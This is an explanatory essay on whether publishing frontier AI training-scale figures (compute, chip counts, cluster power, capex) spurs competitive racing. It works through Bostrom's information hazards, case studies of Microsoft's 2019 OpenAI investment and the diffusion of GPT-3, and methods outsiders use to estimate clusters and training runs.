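# The race-signaling hazard of disclosing frontier AI training scale

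## Training-scale figures and the two ways disclosing them could do harm

To train a large AI model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers, its *parameters*, to fit a body of data. The size of that effort is a fairly good guide to how capable the model will be, so rivals, investors and regulators all want to know it. A *training-scale figure* is any number that indicates this size, whether that is the count of arithmetic operations, the number of chips, the hours they ran, the electric power of the *cluster* (the linked chips that do the work), or the money a company plans to spend on its next cluster. *Frontier* developers, those who train the most capable models of the day, used to publish such figures in their papers, but most have stopped.

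Publishing a training-scale figure could do harm in two ways. It might help a rival build a comparable model by revealing something about how the first one was made, which is the *recipe hazard*. Or it might show rivals where the frontier stands or is heading, and spur them to invest more or take less care. This second risk is the *race-signaling hazard*, a descriptive label rather than an established term.

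Withholding training-scale figures has downsides too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "information asymmetries" between developers and everyone else, which sometimes leave policymakers without the evidence they need. For example, the EU AI Act imposes extra duties on models above a *compute threshold* of 10^25 operations, and a regulator cannot apply that threshold if it has no way of learning how much compute was used to train a model.

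### What the figures measure

The basic figure is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is a rate measured in FLOP per second.

One way to find training compute is to count. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), sets out the reasoning. Passing one *token* (a word or piece of a word) forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, brings the total to three times that. So, with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

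training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. The formula leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which are typically under a tenth of the total. OpenAI also reported training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, and GPT-3 took about 3,600.

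Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and N should include only those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists an open model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure thirty times too high and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

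The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × speed per chip × utilization

*Utilization* is the share of a chip's top speed that the run really achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Take a real case. As Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, record, Meta reported 7.38 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chips to train its Llama 4 models. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 31 days for that. Suppose that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and that utilization is 40 percent (both are assumptions; neither comes from Meta). Then:

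7.38 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Assuming 30 percent utilization lowers the estimate to 0.8 × 10^25, below the EU threshold, and assuming 50 percent raises it to 1.3 × 10^25. Meta's total also covers the whole family of models, so no single run may have been that large.

The same 7.38 million hours would fit 100,000 chips working for three days. Chip-hours therefore indicate the size of the run fairly well but reveal almost nothing about the size of the cluster. The year before, Meta had stated a chip count, 16,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, and Wan and colleagues list the change as a step backwards in disclosure. A power figure does reveal the cluster's size. At the 700 watts Meta quotes per H100, 10,000 chips draw seven megawatts, excluding cooling.

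| Figure | Usual unit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP or petaflop/s-days | How the developer divided the work between parameters and data |
| Chip-hours | Hours on a named chip | Size of the cluster, length of the run, utilization |
| Chip count | Chips, or H100-equivalents where types are mixed | How long the chips ran, and on what |
| Cluster power | Megawatts | Type of chip, and the share used for training |
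| Planned spending | Dollars of capital expenditure | When the chips arrive, and which models they will train |

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips. H100-equivalents express a mixed stock of chips in a single unit. The research group Epoch AI uses them in *Leading AI companies* to estimate how much computing power each developer rents or uses.

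Inferring one row of the table from another can give badly wrong results. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020 came from longer runs rather than bigger clusters, and Google and OpenAI each spread the training of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, respectively, over several clusters. Final training runs also account for a minority of research and development compute spending, according to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. IBM told Wan and colleagues that it had spent $10 million on Granite 3 8B, a small model, and that $2 million of this went to the final pre-training run. A rival who knew only the size of that run and budgeted for it would have set aside a fifth of what IBM spent.

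### Bostrom's information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined the general concept of an *information hazard* as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom leaves out false information, though it also does plenty of damage, because the interesting question is when true information is dangerous.

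Bostrom sorts the hazards partly by how the information travels, and three of his types bear on training scale. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without such details. For example, the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance a capable group needs. Bostrom also includes here the mere demonstration that something can be done, since it makes others more likely to try to repeat it and to succeed. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information that is already public, because this shows would-be imitators which of many avenues to try.

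A FLOP figure published with an architecture and a parameter count resembles a data hazard. News that a run of a certain size produced a certain result is closer to an idea hazard. A press release about a cluster that analysts have already spotted is at most an attention hazard.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy concealment can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable and put more effort into the subject. Withholding a figure may therefore still reveal something to rivals.

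His list also contains a *signaling hazard*, which is different from the race-signaling hazard despite the similar name. It covers words and actions that indirectly reveal a hidden quality of the sender. His example is a serious academic who avoids a topic popular with cranks for fear of looking like one. The race-signaling hazard concerns how a rival reacts to learning the scale of another developer's training effort, regardless of what the figure may imply about the character of the people who published it.

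Bostrom comes close to discussing race effects in two places. In a passage on military research, he argues that a country far ahead of its enemies may gain little by pressing on, because weapons leak or get copied, and faster progress may only carry both sides sooner up the "technology tree" to levels where wars are more destructive. He also credits the Soviet launch of Sputnik 1, which embarrassed the United States, with provoking the Apollo program. He classes this as an *embarrassment hazard* and says that such hazards often take the form of signaling hazard, so his category overlaps here with the race-signaling hazard. The response to Sputnik was enormous, even though the launch probably taught American engineers very little about building rockets.

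None of this shows that publishing a FLOP count is dangerous. Bostrom says he is not trying to determine how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information.

### Four things a figure can convey

A training-scale figure may reveal how a model was made, that such a result is possible, how far along the developer is, or what the developer will build next. One figure can reveal several of these things at once, but they do different kinds of harm.

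**How the model was made.** The recipe hazard concerns this information, and a compute total alone reveals little of it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists nearly equal training compute for two older DeepMind models, 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.63 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. But Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion. A reader who has the compute total and either the parameter count or the token count can calculate the other. For example, dividing GPT-3's compute by six times its parameters gives its 300 billion tokens. The risk of giving away a recipe therefore depends on what else the developer has published or will publish.

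**Knowing that the result is possible** contributes to both hazards. This knowledge is an *existence proof*, which shows that a goal can be reached even when the method stays secret. It lets an engineer stop worrying about dead ends, and it gives an executive a reason to approve the budget, as GPT-3's results may have done for executives at other laboratories. Usually, though, the released model is the proof, and the compute figure adds what it cost. The effect of learning the cost depends on what rivals had guessed. If they had guessed ten times as much, the true figure makes the result look affordable, but if they had thought it was cheap, the figure may put some of them off.

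Disclosing the scale of a finished training run reveals how far along the developer is. This creates the race-signaling hazard, because it gives competitors a target to match, even those that already know how to train a large model. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown 4.8 times a year since 2020, so figures go out of date quickly, and a year-old one may understate the developer's current scale by a factor of almost five.

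Disclosing a developer's planned clusters and budgets also contributes to the race-signaling hazard, and is plausibly the more potent part of it, because rivals still have time to respond before any model exists. A plan shows only that its funders believe the larger scale will pay off, not that it will.

On the racing side, the harm would be *matching investment*, meaning spending that a developer or state makes because it learned of a rival's scale, and would not otherwise have made at that time. The last condition makes this hazard hard to establish, because everyone at the frontier has been spending more each year anyway.

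### How disclosure shrank

In 2020 OpenAI published the training compute of each model in the GPT-3 family and explained the calculation in an appendix, which was ordinary practice at the time. Two years later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* could still list the parameters, training tokens and training FLOP of GPT-3 and its main successors in one table. The largest compute figure was 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Google's PaLM, roughly eight times that of GPT-3.

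Disclosure practice changed in March 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report does not explain which details could cause which harms, so the decision could reflect concern about revealing training recipes, concern about fueling a race, or commercial caution. OpenAI added that it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh the competitive and safety considerations against the scientific value of openness.

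OpenAI's published charts show compute on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1, so readers see ratios but no totals. They also show that OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to accurately predict its final error rate on a body of code. A rival could not work out from this how much OpenAI spent, but it could learn that the return on spending more was fairly predictable. For a board deciding whether to spend, that may well be more useful than knowing the total.

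Disclosure declined unevenly after that. In 2024 several companies gave FLOP counts for the first time, to the team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring of what developers make public. In 2025 the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to about 41, but this is weak evidence by itself because the team had rewritten most of its questions. Comparing the same disclosures across both years gives better evidence. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025, and OpenAI named its compute provider in 2024 and then stopped. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on the nine questions about compute, and of the thirteen companies only IBM and Writer, neither of them at the frontier, disclosed the compute of a final training run. Wan and colleagues observe that the models outsiders believe used the most compute come from the developers that reveal the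 least.

Disclosure had not improved by early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data up to February, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. It adds that developers have not directly reported training compute for US models in recent years, which is true of the leading models but not of IBM's. The public compute totals for the leading models are estimates. Where a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's performance.

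Companies mostly cite trade secrets as their reason for not disclosing. Google told Wan and colleagues that FLOP counts, together with parameters, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", and that bad actors might combine the numbers to work out more. This concern about revealing the recipe is reasonable, since the formula can be worked backwards. Anthropic's standard answer, given to 27 of the 100 questions, was that the information is proprietary. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the growing scarcity of information to companies protecting their advantage in a product market. Neither company's explanation mentions the danger of provoking rivals to spend more. Losing market position would harm Google but might not harm anyone else, and Bostrom lists this kind of risk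 separately, as *intellectual property hazard*.

So the present silence is poor evidence that the race-signaling hazard is real, since commercial interest would explain it just as well. Anyone deciding whether to publish, require or withhold a figure has to judge on other grounds whether rivals who learned it now would do something harmful that they would not have done anyway, and whether that harm would outweigh the good that the public and regulators could do with the figure.

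The first step is to separate the two harms, because they call for different remedies. Rounding a figure to the nearest power of ten makes it useless as a recipe but leaves most of the race signal intact. The second step is to ask whether rivals already know the figure, since disclosing it would then do little further harm. If they don't, the next question is how they will respond, first in theory and then judging by what they did after earlier announcements. That response has to be weighed against the benefits of shared knowledge of scale, including agreements that nobody could check without it. The last question is what form disclosure should take. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses private reports to regulators, which suggests that disclosure need not be all or nothing.

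## Separating help with building from pressure to keep up

The recipe hazard and the race-signaling hazard end the same way, with a rival training a larger model sooner than it otherwise would have. The outcome alone therefore doesn't reveal which of them was at work, and it helps to look at what the rival lacked beforehand. Some companies want to build a model and don't know how. Others know how, or could soon find out, but haven't thought it worth the money. Two questions tell these situations apart:

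- Would a rival that already had the method act differently on learning the figure?
- Would a rival that already knew the figure build faster on learning the method?

Publishing a training-scale figure carries a race-signaling hazard if learning the figure alone would change a rival's plans. A recipe hazard arises when a publication reveals a method that would speed the rival up, whether it describes the method or only gives a figure that reveals it.

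Whether a disclosed figure helps a rival build or pressures it to keep up depends on the rival as much as on the figure. A company with idle chips and experienced engineers may need only a reason to start. A university group that knows the research but has no large cluster can't act on either the help or the pressure. A firm with plenty of money but little experience may respond to both.

A rival usually learns a model's training compute at about the same time as it learns that the model exists and how good it is. If the rival then doubles its budget, it could be responding to the compute figure or to the model itself. To attribute the response to the figure, we would need a rival that had already seen what the model could do and then changed its plans after learning how much compute its training used.

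In practice, applying the test means guessing what a rival would have done without a particular piece of information. Two cases have left enough evidence for a reasonable guess: Microsoft's response to Google in 2019, which is documented in internal emails, and the response of several laboratories to GPT-3 in 2020.

### Microsoft and BERT, 2019

Google published a language model called BERT in 2018, and Microsoft set out to train its own copy of the larger version, BERT-large. That version has 340 million parameters, about a five-hundredth as many as GPT-3. On 12 June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates how the attempt had gone. Their email exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), later became an exhibit in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. *A 2019 email from Microsoft's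 CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) reports that the public version was heavily redacted.

Scott wrote that Microsoft had "the template for the model" but still needed about six months to train it, because its infrastructure wasn't up to the task. Google had BERT for at least six months before that, which by Scott's count gave it a year to put the model into its products and move on to larger ones.

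So a published method did not get Microsoft there quickly. Scott named two gaps, infrastructure and people. He wrote that Microsoft had very smart machine-learning staff, but that the core deep-learning groups in its search, vision and speech teams were very small and would have to learn how to scale up even with more resources. A fuller account of how Google ran its clusters might have shortened those six months, so the recipe hazard still applies here, but to engineering know-how that a paper describing a model mostly leaves out.

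Scott's reaction to the gap looks much more like race-signaling. He admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI and Google's AI laboratories while they competed over game-playing systems. He took them more seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate. Then he compared Google's model training with Microsoft's and "got very, very worried". He put Microsoft "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". Nadella forwarded the email the same day to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and told her that it explained why he wanted "us to do this", meaning the investment in OpenAI, and why Microsoft would then make sure its infrastructure staff delivered.

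The spending followed within weeks. In a confidential memo that same month, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion to invest in OpenAI, according to GeekWire's report on Scott's court testimony in May 2026. Scott warned the board that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, meaning a customer whose demands were large enough to show Microsoft what infrastructure it needed to build. The board agreed, and the companies announced the deal in July. Within six months they had built their first AI supercomputer together, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.

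This looks like matching investment. A company that already had the published method learned how far behind it was in scale and paid to catch up. But using this as evidence about disclosure has two problems.

The more serious problem is where Scott got his information. In the visible text of the exhibit, he cites no compute figure for Google. He inferred the gap from Microsoft's own struggle to train BERT-large and from Google's products. One question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked had jumped by ten percentage points on Google Search because of BERT-like models, and autocomplete in Gmail was getting "scarily good". Scott would still have had both pieces of evidence if Google had kept every FLOP count secret. To hide the gap, Google would have had to keep its best models out of its products, which no company is likely to do just to calm a competitor.

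The other problem is that Microsoft had several reasons to invest. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft and found that rivalry with Amazon's cloud business was a factor throughout the relationship. Hood expected the main financial return to come from Azure revenue. Nadella testified that he and Scott had come to think OpenAI's work on language models was more promising than other approaches, while Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own. Gates's plan would presumably have cost a lot too, so the internal dispute was at least partly about how to catch up. OpenAI also now had a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and it offered Microsoft a commercial license to its technology and exclusive rights to supply its cloud computing. The record is also partial, because Musk's side selected the documents to support his claims.

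An episode in the same files comes closer to testing whether a number alone creates pressure to keep up. In June 2017 Musk, then still at OpenAI, asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Microsoft knew roughly how much hardware OpenAI wanted for its next big project two years before Scott's email. The figure didn't visibly alarm Microsoft. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost made the deal a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. The following January, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI's founding* (2026), Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft get ahead.

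Microsoft's executives were unimpressed by a large planned figure without a convincing result behind it, but were frightened by working products that came with no figure. This is weak evidence that rivals respond more to results than to the scale behind them, at least when they don't yet believe that scale is worth the expense. The evidence is weak because OpenAI approached Microsoft as a customer asking for a favor, and Microsoft weighed the request as a supplier that would bear much of the cost.

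### GPT-3 and the laboratories that followed

By 2020 OpenAI had much stronger evidence for scaling. It published GPT-3's performance, architecture, training settings and training compute together, so a rival that read the paper got both the method and the compute figure. The separate effects of the two have to be estimated, and the most careful attempt is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series Ben Cottier wrote for the think tank Rethink Priorities in 2022.

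Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3. For each, he recorded what the developer had published, when training finished and what it probably cost. He also consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Where he lacked data, he made estimates, each with a range he was 90 percent confident contained the true value.

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was trying to surpass GPT-3 and finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's paper came out. Meta, which explicitly set out to copy GPT-3, published its copy, OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper. How closely each laboratory followed OpenAI's method therefore can't explain how quickly it succeeded.

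*Hyperparameters* are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how large a correction the model makes at each step. Finding good ones takes trial runs, which use compute. Cottier estimates that publishing all of GPT-3's hyperparameters saved a replicator about 8 percent of the total compute cost (1 to 20 percent), or roughly $440,000.

Cottier's derivation shows how much judgment went into his estimate. He started from his own guess that the search for hyperparameters takes 35 percent of a project's compute. A researcher at an industry laboratory put it nearer 10 percent. Cottier gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own and arrived at 16 percent. He then halved this because other developers had published settings for similar models, and a replicator could have started from those.

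Training code, which OpenAI did not release, would have helped some followers much more than others. Cottier estimates that open code would have saved Meta two weeks (one to six weeks). It would have saved EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time researchers also trying to reproduce GPT-3, two months (one to six months). He attributes the difference to Meta's larger and more experienced staff.

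Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind had not realized how useful models like GPT-3 are, or how predictable the returns to making them larger are. The engineers, data and chips were already within their reach. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work on larger language models by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

To reach that number he first asked how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than people in the field would have expected. He made three estimates:

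- The average trend in training compute would have reached GPT-3's level in about June 2022, 25 months after OpenAI published.
- The largest runs often use about ten times as much compute as the trend predicts. Allowing for this, GPT-3 was only two months early.
- A researcher who had trained large models thought that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year sooner.

He gave these weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent:

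0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The eleven-month figure measures how surprising GPT-3 was, not how much it accelerated anyone. Cottier cut it to six months, partly because top developers had been growing more interested in language models since about 2018. He also widened the range because he knew almost nothing about Google's and DeepMind's plans. A developer citing the six-month figure in an argument should know that it began as an extrapolation of compute trends, which Cottier then adjusted by intuition.

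The testimony behind the adjustment is mixed. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of DeepMind's Gopher paper, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". He also said that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, well before OpenAI published GPT-3, so GPT-3 can only have sped up work already under way at DeepMind. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with language models, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but didn't think its size and performance had surprised researchers at the cutting edge.

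Cottier also says he could not tell what had conveyed the message. It could have been the paper, the excitement after its publication, or inside knowledge that passed between laboratories beforehand. It is unclear which of these Irving meant when he mentioned an organizational push.

The timing suggests that the general public's excitement about GPT-3 came from demonstrations and had almost nothing to do with the published compute figure. OpenAI wrote the paper to avoid hype and published it, compute figure included, on 28 May 2020 without its usual blog post. Searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their eventual peak until 11 July, then shot up as early users posted demonstrations, above all of the model writing working software. This conclusion doesn't extend to specialists at Google and DeepMind, who would have read the paper in its first week and known how to interpret a compute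 total.

### Comparing the estimates

| What a follower learned, or could have learned | Who gained | Estimated gain | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters | Anyone copying GPT-3 | 8% of compute cost | 1–20% |
| GPT-3's training code, had it been open | Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code, had it been open | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| That GPT-3 existed and worked | Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1–18 months |

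For a well-funded laboratory, awareness has about thirteen times the effect of method (six months compared with two weeks), and the ranges for Meta and for Google and DeepMind barely overlap. Saving $440,000 would hardly matter to any of these companies.

However, the two weeks concern Meta and the six months concern Google and DeepMind, so part of the difference may come from the companies themselves. In a forecast about later models, Cottier is 90 percent confident that open training code, released a year or more after a model, speeds up the top developers' next releases by no more than a month. He thinks code released alongside a new state-of-the-art result would matter much more, and that is when a developer has to decide what to publish.

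EleutherAI's experience shows that both kinds of information have limited effect on a group without enough compute. Its members knew GPT-3's size, compute and hyperparameters, and they were strongly motivated to build a copy. They stopped at a model of 20 billion parameters because they couldn't get enough chips, even though the cloud company CoreWeave lent them hardware for free. Sid Black, a lead contributor, estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that the group had the necessary skill and lacked only compute, which Cottier thought optimistic. Whether or not the group had the skill, a published figure can't push a group to match an investment it lacks the resources to make.

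One could also object to counting the six months as race-signaling at all. GPT-3's method was largely to make a known design much bigger, so on that view learning the scale was the same as learning the recipe, and the two hazards cannot be separated. The test still gives an answer, because Google and DeepMind already had the design, and learning of GPT-3 made them readier to pay for a larger version. But a laboratory might invest because a competitor is ahead or because it has learned that the investment is a good one. In the second case, it would invest even if the competitor shut down tomorrow. Scott's email is full of worry about a competitor, while Irving's "organizational push" fits either reading. The difference matters to a developer that hopes to calm a race by no longer disclosing its scale, since silence won't make rivals forget that scale is a good investment.

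All of these numbers are expert guesses from 2022. Cottier did most of the research between April and August of that year, as part of his first major project in AI governance, and he warns that he often generalizes from a few cases in one narrow field. Some of the estimates also differ between parts of the series. For example, he puts the time EleutherAI saved by borrowing GPT-3's hyperparameters at two weeks in one chapter and a month in the summary.

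Conditions have also changed since then, with opposing effects on the comparison. All nine developers in the study had published their architectures and hyperparameters. Leading developers now mostly keep such details to themselves, so a leaked or published recipe may be worth more than 8 percent today because it has fewer recent substitutes. Meanwhile, copying a given model gets cheaper, so more companies can act on the mere knowledge that something works. Cottier estimates that Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, against $12 million for GPT-3, partly because of better chips.

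A later case suggests that followers can now move much faster than Meta did. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it reported performed about as well as o1 on reasoning tasks. The gap was only four months, though adding reasoning to an existing model is a smaller job than training GPT-3 from scratch, and DeepSeek may have started before September. OpenAI had given no compute total for o1, so a published total can't have prompted DeepSeek to build R1.

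Together these cases make it plausible that a capable, well-funded rival gains more from knowing that a result is possible and worth paying for than from the published details of how to get it. They don't show that rivals learn this from the training-scale figure. Microsoft was alarmed without a figure. Google and DeepMind received one in the same paper as a striking new model, and could have calculated it from the parameters and tokens listed there. A developer that publishes a model and its results but withholds the FLOP count has probably already revealed most of what these rivals responded to. Announcements that publicize a number before any model, as xAI's did for its Colossus cluster, come closer to isolating the figure's effect, provided that rivals didn't already know it.

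## Which figures tell rivals something they do not already know

A training-scale figure can push a rival to spend more only if it changes what the rival believes. Its effect depends on how good the rival's own estimate was and whether the figure bears on a decision the rival still has to make. The size of a competitor's finished training run is hard to estimate from outside, but the run is over. Rivals can see the competitor's next data center much more easily, and they still have time to respond to it.

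| Figure | Looks back or forward | How outsiders can estimate it | Can they verify it? | How closely it tracks capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-run training compute | Back | Parameters and tokens, if published; otherwise benchmark scores and leaks | Rarely, without the developer's records | Fairly closely until about 2024, less so since |
| Chip-hours or training cost | Back | Executives' remarks, rental prices | Rarely; much depends on what the developer counts | About as closely as compute; cost also varies with chip prices |
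| Chips in a running cluster | Present | Site power, suppliers, landlords | Roughly | Loosely; it limits the size of the next run |
| Site power | Present, and two to three years ahead | Satellite images, permits | Yes, usually to within a factor of 1.4 | Loosely; the user may be unknown |
| Annual capex | Back in accounts, forward in guidance | Company filings | Yes, once spent | Very loosely |
| Announced future capacity | Forward | Permits and images once building starts | Not before building starts | Unknown until someone trains on it |

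### Sizing a cluster from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers size data centers they have never entered. In a satellite image, an AI data center differs from a warehouse in having cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation. The researchers count the cooling units and the fans on each, estimate from manufacturers' specifications how much heat they can remove, and work back to the power of the computing equipment, called IT power:

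IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, gives a chip count. Permits can be used to check the model's estimates. For seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

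Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But its researchers initially calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

Suppliers can reveal some of what pictures of a site don't show. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 chillers at xAI's second Memphis site in August 2025, enough to cool about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The pictures didn't show the power source, but they traced it to a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi, and then to Solaris, a listed company that rents out gas turbines. xAI accounted for 67 percent of Solaris's order book, or 1,140 megawatts, so Solaris's investors could learn roughly how large xAI planned to make the site.

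Rivals probably know more than the public does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the chiller count, sells its data-center model to companies. Some companies also rent computing capacity to their rivals. Google, whose laboratory DeepMind competes with Anthropic, rents capacity to Anthropic, and SpaceX, the parent of Musk's AI business, rents it to both Anthropic and Google. Contracts may limit who inside these companies sees the details, but each company knows how many chips it has rented out. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025.

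OpenAI's disclosures allow a direct test of how much such a figure adds to outside estimates. In 2025 the company said its total computing power was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, and that it expected 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the last figure to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of about 1.2 to 2.2 million. It also made an estimate without the disclosure, from press reports of OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, and got 1.64 million, with a range of 1.1 to 2.4 million. So for 2025 the disclosure barely changed the estimate and narrowed the range only a little. It mattered more for the end of 2024, when the disclosed power implied 384,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter fewer than the 506,000 estimated from spending.

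Rivals would learn more if Anthropic disclosed a power figure. OpenAI's memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, whereas an estimate based on reported spending gives 42 percent. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain the gap, but a rival relying on public sources can't tell whether either does.

The sites in Epoch AI's database held only an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a range of 30 to 78 percent. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips. Most importantly, a picture of a building doesn't show who is using it or for what.

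Capex is easier to find but less informative. Listed companies report it and usually forecast it for the year ahead. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, so an extra $10 billion buys roughly a quarter of a gigawatt. But most of the world's AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to frontier laboratories, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so most of the spending on their behalf is mixed in with other spending in the accounts of companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. A laboratory's own compute budget is more informative. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

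### Estimating a finished training run

Outsiders' estimates for individual training runs are much less reliable. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts its figures into three grades, each with a 90 percent range. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The estimate of GPT-4's compute is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

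When a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. Using models whose compute is known, Epoch fits a curve relating score to compute for each benchmark, then finds the compute that corresponds to the closed model's scores. This method produced its estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It assumes that the closed model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the others do. If Anthropic had found a much more efficient way to train, the estimate would be too high, and the efficiency gain would be valuable information for a rival.

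In early 2025 an article described Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP model. Anthropic told the article's author that the model was not in that class and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" (the correction appears on Willison's blog, 2025). Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP from such remarks. A rough check gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within that range, assuming $30 million spent on H100-class chips at $2 an hour, or 15 million chip-hours, and the speed and utilization assumed earlier for Llama 4. Anthropic's small disclosure meant that anyone who had believed the article could cut their estimate severalfold. But Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, so the correction also made its plans look larger.

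The leading closed models of 2026 have no public compute totals. In July 2026, the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list was still that of xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Other developers have very probably trained larger models since.

What they do have for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a chip count. OpenAI said that Astra was its largest training run yet and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the training) at its site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Suppose that the run used exactly 100,000 GB200s, each worth 2.53 H100s on Epoch AI's conversion, at 40 percent utilization and in 8-bit arithmetic:

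- one month of training gives 5 × 10^26 FLOP
- three months give 1.6 × 10^27
- nine months give 4.7 × 10^27

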